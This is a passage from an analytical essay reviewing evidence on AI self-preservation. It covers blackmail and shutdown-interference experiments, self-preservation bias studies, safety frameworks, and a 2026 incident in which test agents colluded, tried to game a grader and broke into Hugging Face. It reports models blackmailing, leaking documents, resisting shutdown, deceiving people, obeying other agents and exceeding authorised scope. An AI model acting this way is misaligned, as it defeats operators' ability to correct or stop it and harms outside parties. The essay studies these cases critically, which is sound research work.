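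The researchers also ran versions in which the model had no assigned goal and would be replaced by a better system that shared its goals. Salib reports high rates of blackmail there too. These runs are the most useful for separating the causes, because the coffee argument predicts little resistance in them. A robot whose only goal is to get the coffee fetched should not resist being replaced by a better robot that will fetch it. If the models resisted anyway, imitation or training looks like a more likely cause than the task.

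The task explanation can still be defended, however. In one run, Claude Opus 4 reasoned that it could not verify Kyle's claim about the successor's priorities, and that after the wipe "I lose all ability to advance my mandate". This reasoning is close to Russell's argument, though the model, like the Bing chatbot, may only have been repeating what it had read. A model's written reasoning also doesn't always reflect how it reached its decision.

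Another part of the study removed the threat instead. The company adopted a policy that conflicted with the model's goal, and an apparent competitor asked for confidential plans. The researchers made clear that the model would not be replaced for refusing and would gain nothing by helping. All 16 models leaked documents, at rates from 4% to 100%. Self-preservation can't explain these leaks, which suggest that a conflict between a model's goal and its employer's can be enough to cause misconduct.

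Boudry dismisses the blackmail result as role-play. He argues that the model produces text that fits the fiction and has no plan that persists once the fiction ends, just as ChatGPT can write a love letter without being in love. The set-up does read like a thriller, with a secret affair, a deadline, and emails showing that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind. Salib himself says that these emails were there to limit the model's options, and that without them many models would doubtless have tried persuasion first.

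The possibility that a model is role-playing is a good reason not to infer a lasting survival drive. It doesn't support the reply that the danger is human misuse, though, because a model can role-play without being ordered to. If a model will blackmail someone because its inbox resembles the plot of a film, harm may begin without a malicious person. As a commenter told Boudry, resistance in some contexts is enough to refute his statement that today's models are "completely indifferent" to being shut down. Boudry replied that the model still didn't care about being shut down, but agreed that the behaviour was worrying enough.

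Later work at Anthropic gives the imitation explanation some support. Chin reports that in May 2026 the company trained Claude on examples of AI safety principles and stories about well-behaved AIs, and that its blackmail rate in one test fell from 65% to 19%. More recent Claude models score at or near zero on the original blackmail test. These results suggest that stories about badly behaved AIs may have helped cause the behaviour. But the training could have reduced blackmail without reversing its cause, and the newer models may also recognise a famous test. In the original study, models blackmailed less often when they suspected that the scenario was fake.

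The 96% blackmail rate shows that the models needed no instruction to protect themselves. It does not predict how often models would blackmail people in real offices, because the scenario was built to leave few other options. Anthropic had not seen this kind of blackmail in real use when it published the study.

### Shutdown in the middle of a task

The safety group Palisade Research used a much less dramatic scenario. It gave models a series of simple maths problems on a computer and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut the machine down. A model could let this happen and leave the series unfinished, or interfere with the shutdown and carry on.

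Chin reports that in the first trials, in May 2025, OpenAI's o3 interfered with shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when it had no instruction about it, and in 7 of 100 when it was instructed to allow it. Palisade then expanded the study to thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs without an instruction to comply. When the user's message included an instruction to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 2% of runs when the instruction gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

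Models obeyed less often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions. In the worst case, a model interfered with shutdown in 97% of runs despite an explicit instruction not to.

These results are the clearest evidence that self-preservation can occur without a human order. The person in the experiment asked for answers to maths problems and, in many runs, also asked the model to accept shutdown, the opposite of the order that the misuse reply requires. An advocate who said in 2023 that a machine would protect itself only if told to was making a claim about all such systems, and by 2025 there were thousands of counterexamples.

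Thorstad finds the high rates of resistance without an instruction unsurprising, because the models had a task and no reason to think the shutdown was more than an interruption. That seems right, and it amounts to accepting the second cause. He still thinks the study does little to show that future systems would resist shutdown during a catastrophe. His reasons are that nothing harmful was at stake, it was one study of one task, most of the resistance after clearer instructions came from Grok 4, and even clearer instructions had eliminated resistance in a similar test.

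All four points bear on catastrophe, and the first two are strong. They matter less for the misuse reply, because a harmless maths quiz can refute it as well as any other test. The third depends on which runs you count. Most of the thirteen models complied, which is reassuring, but the three Thorstad calls the most capable all resisted nearly every time when nobody had mentioned compliance.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda published the similar test in 2025 as Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* They built their own version of Palisade's environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro in it 1,000 times under each of several sets of instructions. They counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately made the request that would shut it down.

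| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Complete the tasks, with no advance word about shutdown | 7% |
| The same, with a warning that a shutdown message may come and that the model must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over all other instructions, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, with news that a newer model will replace this one after a wipe | 100% |
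| Shut down only after submitting the answers | 100% |

The 7% figure makes the model look worse than it was, because a model that tried to hand in its answers early or looked around before complying counted as non-compliant under this rule. Palisade counted only successful sabotage. But in some of the failures after a warning, Gemini did try to interfere with the shutdown.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the models had two conflicting instructions, and that it was unclear to them which took priority. In every run where Gemini failed to comply after a warning, its written reasoning included the aim of finishing the task or at least saving its progress. Its reasoning also included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle in 33% of non-compliant runs without the warning and 89% of those with it. In the comments, one of the researchers compared this to an escape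 room. If a voice announces that picking up the key will end the game early, a player may well assume that getting round the voice is the real puzzle.

This is strong evidence against a built-in survival drive. A system that valued its own existence should have resisted when it learned of the wipe and kept resisting after the maths was finished. The last row of the table also supports LeCun's 2019 remark that a robot loses its reason to stay on once the coffee has arrived. The clarified instructions in the third row worked like a large enough penalty k in the coffee calculation.

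The original warning was also a safeguard, and a fairly natural one, but it failed to produce immediate compliance in 16% of runs. One commenter compared it to taking a quiz after hearing that someone may come for your pen and that you should let them have it, a situation in which few people would hide the pen. Palisade's own clarified instructions also worked less well than Google DeepMind's when Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried them in the new environment. LeCun seems to have been right that a safeguard can fix the problem, but too confident that a sensible designer would easily find the right one.

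A perfect score also doesn't rule out rare failures. If a model complies in all of 1,000 runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, published a one-week student project that repeated the comparison with OpenAI's o4-mini. The model resisted in about 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's instructions and in none of 100 with clarified ones. That agrees with Google DeepMind's result, though a sample this small can't exclude a failure rate of 3%.

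Rajamanoharan and Nanda classify the behaviour as accident risk rather than misalignment, a term they reserve for a model pursuing its own agenda. Some of the runs would count as misalignment under a broader definition that includes any rule-breaking that nobody asked for and that comes from what the system pursues. The behaviour isn't misuse under either definition. The criticism that the instructions were ambiguous weakens one alternative to the misuse explanation, that the model has an innate will to live, but strengthens another, that it was trying to complete an ordinary task.

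Commenters on the post disagreed about how reassuring this was. One distinguished narrow instrumental reasoning, in which a model resists shutdown because it would prevent the model from finishing its current task, from a general tendency that training instills and the model carries between situations. He thought the narrow kind fully explained the results, and it worried him much less because a developer can write into the system prompt that shutdown always comes first. Another argued that the result would be much the same without a general tendency if each new copy of a model, given each new task, concluded that staying on would help. He also doubted that developers could list every harmful shortcut in advance.

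Both agreed that the instructions had solved this case. They disagreed about whether instructions will keep working as companies train models on longer tasks, and a test with a few maths problems can't settle that. Palisade itself suspects that training is part of the cause, because reinforcement learning on maths and coding may reward models for getting around obstacles. If so, clearer instructions restrain a tendency that training keeps strengthening. Chin adds that Palisade later saw some resistance to shutdown in a robot too, and that, again, instructions to allow shutdown reduced the resistance without eliminating it.

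### Newer models and verified requests

By October 2026, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) had run a broader test on newer models and more realistic work. It inserted a request to stop into records of partly finished programming tasks and asked a model to respond. The model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its authorised operator, so doubt about the sender was not a good reason to continue. The test covered seven models and 150 tasks or recorded sessions, with six different requests at ten points in each, for a total of 63,000 trials.

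The models usually stopped, failing to comply in 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of trials across the three collections of tasks. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had failure rates close to zero in all three, while the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B reached 11.7% in one. These rates are much lower than Palisade's early figures, but an agent that companies run millions of times a day can still fail often at a 1% rate.

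In most of these failures, the models seem to have been carrying on with their work rather than resisting dramatically. In recorded sessions with real developers, about 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models explained that the task came first or was nearly finished. When Moonshot's Kimi K3 was told that it had used 95% of its budget and must stop, it responded, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In every collection, models failed least often when the message said that the requesting team had cancelled the task. This is what we would expect from the second cause, since a cancelled task leaves the model with no work to finish.

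A habit learned in training would probably produce a similar pattern, and the reasons models give are not necessarily the real ones. Biyani and colleagues used another AI system to sort those reasons, and in one collection the models gave no reason for about half of the failures. But none of the requests told a model to keep itself running.

Without the signature check, the models stopped less reliably. Fable 5's failure rate on one collection rose from 0% to 23%, and Qwen's from 11.7% to 47.5%. Some of this increase may be sensible caution, since an agent that stops whenever any text tells it to is easy to sabotage. When the researchers hid false shutdown requests in files that the models read, Fable 5 obeyed only 1 of 32, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26. The refusals that followed a successful check are therefore the strongest evidence against the misuse reply.

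### Judging one's own replacement

Another kind of experiment tests whether a model decides differently about replacing an AI system when it is cast as that system. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (April 2026), Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues presented 23 models with 1,000 invented choices between an installed AI system and a slightly better candidate. Each model answered every question twice, once in the role of the installed system and once as the candidate.

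Suppose the installed system scores 80 on average and the candidate scores 81.5. A model may reasonably think that a 1.5-point gain justifies a switch, or that it doesn't. But it is inconsistent if it says the gain is too small when answering as the installed system, and says the company should switch when answering as the candidate. The self-preservation rate is the share of the 1,000 choices in which a model gives that pair of answers. Thirteen of the 23 models had a rate above 40%. Rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4.

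The researchers never told the models to preserve themselves, and in one variation they told them to accept replacement. With that instruction, one Qwen model's self-preservation rate fell from 76.6% to 32.1%, and the rate for a version trained to reason at length fell from 33.2% to 3.2%. The bias also persisted when the installed system was a known security risk.

The role-play criticism is strongest here. A model given the part of the installed system may argue for that system only because of the part, and might argue for the other side just as readily. Two results fit this reading. The bias shrank when the researchers described the candidate as a fine-tuned version of the installed system, much as a person might feel less threatened by a promotion than by a rival. Models that reasoned longer before answering were also less biased, whereas a system planning to survive might be expected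 to get better at it with more thought. However, Migliarini and colleagues warn that models with time to reason sometimes notice that they are being tested.

The label "self-preservation" may also cover two different things. When the researchers asked OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b for a neutral opinion, it mostly favored keeping the installed system if the gap was small, so the answer that differed was the candidate's, which favored replacement. With larger gaps, the neutral opinion favored the candidate, and the answer that differed was the installed system's, which opposed replacement. Across the models, the researchers attribute most of the inconsistency to the installed system, but about half of their scenarios had a gap of less than two points.

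A low score isn't always good either, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by nearly any challenger, including some with worse results than its own. The models only gave recommendations, so the study is better evidence that a role can distort a model's judgment than that a model will act to stay running. Imitation seems the most likely cause, though training may have contributed.

Work at the University of California suggests the same thing. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers there had seen models act to preserve other models. The researchers thought the models might be copying the human tendency to protect loved ones and even strangers. Keeping another system running doesn't obviously help a model finish its own task, so imitation explains this behavior better than the coffee argument does. The researchers' explanation also doesn't require anyone to have asked for the behavior.

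### From misuse to misalignment in a safety framework

Google DeepMind's rules for its most powerful models began with misuse and later expanded to cover other causes. The company published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Google DeepMind (2025) announced the second version on 4 February and wrote that the first had "primarily focused on misuse risk", the risk that hostile people would use a model's abilities to cause harm. The second version added the risk that an autonomous system might deliberately undermine human control.

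The third version of the framework addressed shutdown more explicitly. In its announcement of 22 September, Google DeepMind (2025) extended the framework to future cases in which misaligned models might interfere with their operators' ability to "direct, modify or shut down their operations". Anthropic and Palisade had both published their results since the February version, though the timing alone doesn't show that these prompted the change.

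A framework can start with misuse even if its writers don't think misuse is the only danger. They may have begun with the problem they understood best, as Bengio did in his essay. But the order in which they added risks mattered in practice, because a company whose rules cover only hostile users has no rule requiring it to check whether a model resists its own operators.

The newer rules were also weaker. The framework is built around critical capability levels, thresholds at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. For most risks, these levels help determine how much risk the company will accept. For misalignment, the third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* called the levels "exploratory and intended for illustration only" and gave no explicit criteria for acceptable risk. Version 3.1, from April 2026, merged misalignment with the risks of AI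 that does AI research. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the update, judged it an improvement overall but found that the framework still relied on the company's own judgment, with limited outside accountability.

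## How the concessions were used once agents caused real incidents

In July 2026, AI agents attacked an outside company without being told to. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each task gives an agent software with a known flaw, and the agent has to exploit the flaw to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work separately.

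About 1,200 of the agents found an unauthorised way to communicate and worked together to cheat on the test. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and broke into its servers. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, three outside researchers who spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they relied on AI agents for much of the analysis, including copies of a model that had taken part in the attack, and they warn that some errors probably remain.

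### What the agents were trying to do

Many ExploitGym tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the benchmark's paper and concluded that an automated grader would also check how they got the flag. OpenAI's grader did not check this, so they could have got full marks by submitting the flags. Instead, they started large projects to fool the grader, and broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for information about it.

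The full report, also published by Redwood Research, examines the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted to learn about the grader or gain access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 mentioned helping other agents or the group. (An AI system did the sorting, and the investigators had no time to check it carefully.)

The agents pursued success at the test, and some risked or ended their own runs to help others succeed. This matters most for the argument about self-preservation. One agent with a very large budget left hesitated to stop early for an experiment, then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another tried something risky at a fellow agent's request and was not heard from again.

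These sacrifices were probably less generous than they sound. Many of the volunteers had concluded that the grader would disqualify them anyway, or had almost used up their budgets, so they had little to lose. The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment declined to run it when its own turn came, because the risk to its task was too great.

Even so, a system with a strong survival drive should not behave this way. This behavior also counts against Russell's loose claim about "any goal whatsoever", but not against his conditional argument, because an agent should end its run if doing so does more for its goal.

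In the first big incident, the agents pursued nearly all the usual instrumental subgoals other than staying switched on, the one that critics and advocates had spent years arguing about. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began seeking whatever might be useful to the group, such as access, information and credentials.

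AISI had its own incident that month while testing agents' hacking ability. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent invented several people to pressure a programmer into accepting malicious code. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone, and AISI found no resulting harm.

### "The agents only did what they were told"

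Many commentators said that OpenAI's agents had simply carried out their assignment. Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity at Loughborough University, told Live Science that any failure lay with people. Buckley said they had built a test that measured success by whether the model achieved an objective, relaxed some of the usual controls, and underestimated how good the model would be at finding an unexpected route. The computer scientist Cal Newport argued that systems built for ExploitGym are supposed to get round restrictions and break into servers, and saw no "rogue" agent or surprising new capability.

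This response fits the concession that a machine does harm only when a person directs it to. A commenter on Boudry's essay put it most bluntly, writing in Dutch that the incident came after a human gave the order to break in. An advocate who had said that the danger comes from human orders would have to agree that there had been an order of sorts, since OpenAI did tell the agents to hack something.

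But the instructions told each agent to exploit only a specified flaw in a specified program. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the models may not have considered their work cheating. The transcripts Wijk and colleagues read in August rule that out for many of the agents. One agent wrote that the user had authorised only the target server, not Hugging Face's systems. Another reasoned that the attack was outside the intended scope, but that its task was impossible and its peers were carrying it out, so "We should continue."

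Some agents were following instructions from other agents. OpenAI describes one that paused because it recognised that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and went ahead. So "they did what they were told" is partly true, but in this case the instruction came from another agent that had no authority to give it.

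Scott Alexander thought that nobody familiar with the literature on AI risk should have been surprised by the incident, and he twice addressed the claim that the AI was only following instructions. In *The Hugging Face Incident*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he granted that "in some sense the AI was only doing what it was told", though he said he was assuming that the prompt didn't forbid hacking other companies for the answers. He thought that people who used this point to play down the incident were missing the point. In a follow-up, *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, he wrote that in one sense the answer to whether the AI had done what it was told was "a clear no", since the test had asked for the intended method. He said "the whole problem" was that, in another sense, the AI was doing what its training had given it an incentive to do.

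In *Going rogue*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström responded directly to Buckley's argument. He agreed that the models had not replaced OpenAI's objective with one of their own, and were still trying to maximise their test scores. But he pointed out that the same is true of the paperclip maximiser, the imaginary AI that destroys everything because it pursues the objective people gave it. So saying that a model "didn't go rogue" in this sense doesn't show that there is no need to worry.

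I think Häggström's reply succeeds because its logic is sound, but it doesn't show how close the July agents came to anything of that sort.

The response also gives up most of the original objection. Anyone who says that an agent was "just completing a task", over several days and past many obstacles, is describing a system with a goal in the behavioural sense, as Russell did with his robot. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, largely agreed with Buckley about what had happened but drew a gloomier conclusion. In NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong*, he explained that models will pursue an assigned goal by any available means unless their developers train them otherwise, and that competition gives companies little reason to add safety controls on their own.

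### "The fault was poor test security"

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, argued most forcefully that the incident was an ordinary engineering failure. She said on a programme posted by the institute that basic engineering practices "could have perfectly prevented this incident". She also thought that talk of autonomy or intent helped OpenAI by letting it escape responsibility while making its models look extremely powerful.

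OpenAI's account supports much of this. The company ran these tests without the safeguards it uses in its public products. It also wasn't running its systems for monitoring models' reasoning, which it says would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In late May, one of its teams had noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security problem in July didn't know how significant this was. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

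That last result suits anyone who relies on the concession that today's AI products are harmless. The product was fairly safe, a critic can say, and the trouble came from a research model that the public could never have used. (About 5% of the agents in the attack did run on a public model, GPT-5.6 Sol, though without its usual filters against hacking.)

A hundredfold reduction is less comforting because companies run agents so many times. Suppose 5% of runs would compromise infrastructure without the extra safeguards and 0.05% would with them. In 20,000 runs with the safeguards, about ten would still compromise infrastructure.

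Security also explains why the agents got out, but not why they tried. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, said in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* that focusing only on securing test environments is a "losing battle". Developers can strengthen the barriers, but in six months the agents will be much more capable, and if they have the same motivations they will look for the remaining holes. Khlaaf may well be right that better engineering would have stopped these particular agents, but a company that fixes only its security is relying on staying ahead of its own models.

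Bad test design is part of the explanation too. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. AISI likewise found that some of its prompts had led agents to conclude wrongly that no legitimate solution existed. But in other runs its agents overstepped even though they had the instructions they needed.

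If Khlaaf is right, one of the world's leading AI companies left out the safeguards that LeCun, in the older debate, had been sure nobody would leave out. That would count against the view that self-interest and common sense will lead developers to install them.

### "There is no evidence that they resisted shutdown"

Boudry was responding to a reader who wanted him to take the risk more seriously. The reader began with a concession: "A year ago or so, AI didn't have goals—it was just a chatbot." The reader then said that agents now pursued goals for about an hour at a time, and that longer-running ones had caused the Hugging Face incident.

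Boudry replied with his distinction between the goals of evolved creatures and those of digital systems. He wrote that the agent that attacked Hugging Face didn't care about its existence apart from the task, and that there was no evidence it had resisted shutdown or reprogramming. He compared it to a chess engine, which is entirely devoted to checkmate but indifferent to being switched off just before the winning move.

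The investigators' findings give Boudry better evidence than he cited. Some agents gave up their own runs. Others found that Hugging Face had locked them out and decided to wait or told their peers that this line of work was no longer viable. The agent that had started the main message board handed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The coffee argument predicts such a handover when a better-equipped successor is available.

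However, the incident was a poor test of resistance to shutdown. A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. Redwood Research's version of the report says that an outside process probably ended their runs, and nothing suggests that the agents knew about it in advance, so they probably had no chance to resist. The laboratory experiments are much better evidence because the models were warned, and some of them did resist.

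Boudry was also wrong to say that when Hugging Face's security team intervened, "that was the end of it". According to OpenAI, after the agents lost access to Hugging Face, they turned back to OpenAI's internal systems from 13 to 19 July and gained full control of a research cluster. They stopped only after OpenAI noticed and began ending the runs. OpenAI reports no attempt to resist this, so Boudry's narrower claim still holds.

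This exchange rests on the concession that a language model has no wish to survive unless somebody gives it one. Boudry may be right about that, but the attack still happened. If advocates have taught an audience to watch for a machine that tries to preserve itself, the audience may be reassured by one that doesn't, even while it is breaking into another company's systems.

Boudry doesn't go that far. He thinks AI systems may imitate human self-preservation so closely that nobody could tell the difference from their behaviour, and he supports hard limits on long-running autonomous agents without proper guardrails. He proposes making every objective conditional, so that a system pursues it only until someone in authority says otherwise, and he sees no reason this should be impossible. The behaviour of the July agents suggests it may be difficult, because many of them accurately restated an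 explicit condition in their task about which flaw to use and still broke it.

### "'Rogue' is a misleading word"

Glyn Moody, in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), called "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes for good headlines and obscures important issues. He still took the incidents seriously, describing them in detail and reporting that researchers were increasingly concerned and calling for a slowdown. Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*, written after both August reports, was more scornful and complained of hundreds of "breathless headlines".

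"Rogue" can mean either that a system has developed an agenda of its own or that it has gone well outside what its operators allowed. The critics are right that nobody has shown the first, but the July agents clearly did the second. Scientific American used both senses in one article. It wrote in the summary that the agent had pursued its objective far beyond what researchers intended, then quoted the computer security expert Alan Woodward as saying that this was not really "running amok".

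The essayist Venkatesh Rao (2026), in a piece written with the help of AI, drew a more useful distinction between three kinds of autonomy. Rao argues that the incident did not demonstrate goal autonomy, in which a system invents an independent final objective. Planning autonomy clearly occurred, and so, to some extent, did organisational autonomy, since the agents divided up work and set rules for one another. Rao thinks that enthusiasts jump from the planning to talk of machine civilisation, while sceptics conclude from the lack of an independent final objective that this was an "ordinary security incident".

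Advocates who placed all the danger in future machines with goals of their own made it easier for sceptics to treat the absence of a private agenda in July as a reason for calm. Russell's argument for concern never depended on a private agenda.

Moody's worry about language is still partly justified, because "the model went rogue" can sound like an excuse for the company that ran it. The journalist Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, addressed this in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. He had once avoided humanlike descriptions of models for the same reason. But he argued that a laboratory can be responsible for what its models do without fully controlling them, and that the attack showed both.

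### Did the concessions weaken the safety case?

A concession could have hurt the advocates in July in three ways. Critics might have quoted it back at them. Critics might have relied on the same premise without getting it from any advocate, and the advocates could not have objected because they had already conceded it. Or advocates might have had to explain why they no longer believed what they had said.

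No clear example has come to light of a writer quoting a safety advocate's concession after an incident. Nobody seems to have searched systematically, though, and with so many people commenting, one may well exist. The nearest case is Boudry's essay, which quotes Drexler on what training selects for. Drexler has written about AI risk for years, but this was the central argument of his essay, not a reluctant concession to an opponent. Boudry also says he found Drexler's essay only recently, after reaching many of the same conclusions himself.

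Boudry does use other advocates' words against them, but those words defend talking about AI goals rather than concede anything. He quotes the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, as saying that people talk about AI systems' motivations because doing so is "useful and predictive". He presents this as proof that the group takes the existence of such drives for granted. Conceding less would not have helped the advocates in this instance.

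Several critics relied on the same premises independently. Boudry had already published a paper on the evolution of AI with the philosopher Simon Friederich, and his distinction between two kinds of goal follows from his views on natural selection. Khlaaf argued from security engineering, and Newport from how the software around the model works. One person who wrote to Newton insisted that "The only intent comes from the prompt that starts the action", which is almost exactly the misuse concession, but nothing suggests he learned it from a safety advocate.

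The cases in which advocates explained a change of position are minor. Alexander revised his answer on whether the AI had done as it was told, which was easy because he had stated the assumption behind it. Boudry's reader explained that chatbots without goals had given way to agents with them. This limited the old claim to the past but dated the change too late, since models were already interfering with shutdown to finish their tasks by mid-2025. Cotra published a list of things about the attack that had surprised her, including its scale and the agents' interest in the grader, but she was correcting her expectations about one incident, not withdrawing a claim about what language models are.

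All this fits the rival explanation that the critics would have said the same things without the concessions. So does the popularity of the claim that the attack was a marketing stunt. Newton heard from people who made this claim, and Häggström criticised a Swedish robotics professor for suggesting that it might be true. A stunt would have been expensive, since OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned training run of this kind in late August. No advocate had ever conceded that AI companies fake their accidents, so people who want to dismiss an incident can evidently find a reason without an advocate's help.

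The rival explanation accounts only for critics, not for the people listening to both sides. A concession may have misled those listeners into expecting that a dangerous machine would have a private agenda or refuse to be switched off. Nobody has measured this. A survey would have been more useful before July, but it could still ask people which signs of danger they would look for and whether they had heard advocates say that chatbots have no goals.

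There is firmer evidence of harm from a related habit, trusting a judgement about old models after new ones have arrived. AISI had allowed the models it tested to use the open internet because it considered the risk acceptable with earlier generations. It now admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". It had also not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. Nothing connects these decisions to any advocate's remarks about harmless chatbots. But AISI's judgement, like PauseAI's undated assurance about "current" models, had no set date after which it would need to be reviewed.

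## Replies that claimed too much

Some advocates tried to avoid these concessions by granting the critics nothing. They ended up defending claims as sweeping as "language models have no goals", or describing experiments in ways that the records don't support, and some of their replies seem less sensible than conceding too much.

### "Any goal whatsoever"

Russell's remark that any goal gives a machine a reason to preserve itself is false as stated. A program whose only goal is to switch itself off at midnight has no reason to survive until one o'clock. The remark is useful in debate because it requires almost no facts about the machine, but like a concession in principle, it can be refuted by one counterexample.

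Alex Turner, then a doctoral student, was trying to prove a precise version of the idea when LeCun and Russell argued about it in September 2019. He later complained that the whole exchange was confused, although he often agreed with Russell and Bengio. The *Scientific American* essay had argued that AI has no survival instinct because it never evolved, and Turner objected that something other than evolution might produce one. But he thought the essay raised a good question about why the objective people choose for a machine must reward seeking power.

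Turner thinks the debaters should have specified an environment and the objectives the machine might have, then asked how likely it was that seeking power would be the best plan, or that training would produce a machine that seeks power. "Any goal whatsoever" and "nobody would be that stupid" are poor answers to that question.

Turner and colleagues published their theorems in 2021. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, explains them and then argues that they prove much less than people have taken from them. They define the power of a position s as

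Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

Here V\*(s) is the most reward an agent can collect from state s onwards, and R(s) is the reward for already being there. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a later reward counts compared with an earlier one. E is the average over all the reward schemes the agent might have, and the factor in front keeps the total finite for very patient agents. The theorems show that a state with more options has at least as much power under most reward schemes, where "most" refers to a count, for any given scheme, of how many ways of shuffling the rewards among the states favour each state being compared.

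In a simplified example, a patient agent can settle permanently in any of five states, one of which is being switched off, and each state has a different reward. Across all the ways of assigning the five rewards to the states, the off state gets the highest reward in one fifth, so the other four fifths favour staying on. Turner and colleagues concluded that such agents "would generally stop us from deactivating them" if they could. Because a fifth of the assignments favour being switched off, the result supports a claim about "most goals", not "any goal".

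Thorstad replies by replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has 20 states and there are still four others, the best state is in Dreamland in 20 out of 24 cases, or 83%. By the same reasoning, most agents would choose to enter Dreamland and stay there. A clever agent would presumably notice that the 20 states are much alike, but if so, counting states doesn't tell us much about shutdown either.

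Thorstad also denies that shuffling an agent's rewards shows how it is likely to behave. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. There are many more ways to harm her than to help her, so most shuffles of his values would make him a criminal, but that doesn't mean he was ever close to becoming one.

The argument fails when it moves from "most possible reward schemes" to "most systems that training produces". Turner has come to a similar view. He has added a warning to his older writing that it is a mistake to treat rewards as specifying a system's goal, because in training they only strengthen or weaken particular habits. The result still holds for perfect planners, which do better under most reward schemes if they avoid a state that ends all their options.

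### Systems that only half pursue a goal

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, questioned an earlier step in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), published three months before ChatGPT appeared. She observed that people expect AI systems to be goal-directed because such systems are useful, and then conclude that goal-directed systems will want to control everything. She suspected that "goal-directed" changed its meaning between the premise and the conclusion.

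The conclusion holds for a utility maximiser, which always takes the action that scores best on one fixed measure. Grace calls anything that pushes towards a goal less consistently a pseudo-agent. Her examples range from a thermostat to a machine that builds a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees. At the weak end, she imagines a robot with a huge list of if-then rules, which reliably tidies a house but never looks for a new way to do it. People are pseudo-agents too, since true maximising takes more computation than any physical thing can do.

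Grace also doubted that customers would want anything close to a maximiser, because employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules. Some theorists expect inconsistent systems to become maximisers anyway by correcting their own inconsistencies. Grace gives the counterexample of a creature that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices a problem with oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, but its preferences are still circular.

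Grace rejects the premise that a system which tends to bring something about will take every effective opportunity to do so. Her objection still allows the weaker claim that the more consistently a system searches for whatever works, the more reason it has to protect itself.

She adds that taking over the world is worthwhile only for a system with long-term goals. A player in a timed chess game, for example, has no reason to stop and accumulate resources. Short-term goals would limit the scale of a system's plans, but the system could still have a reason to resist shutdown, just as the chess player has a reason to stop someone from clearing the board.

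One of Grace's sketches has held up poorly. In it, customers mostly want systems like GPT that transform inputs without trying to bring anything about, but companies built agents as soon as they could. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents found the kind of strange routes that her tidying robot would never look for. But some of those agents stopped to wait or gave up where others carried on, so they were hardly consistent maximisers.

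### From staying on to taking over

Thorstad separates three claims that advocates often conflate. Goal Realization holds that things like power would help with many different goals. Goal Pursuit holds that many intelligent agents will pursue such things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit holds that they will pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently if they succeed. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, and he likes to be paid every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law.

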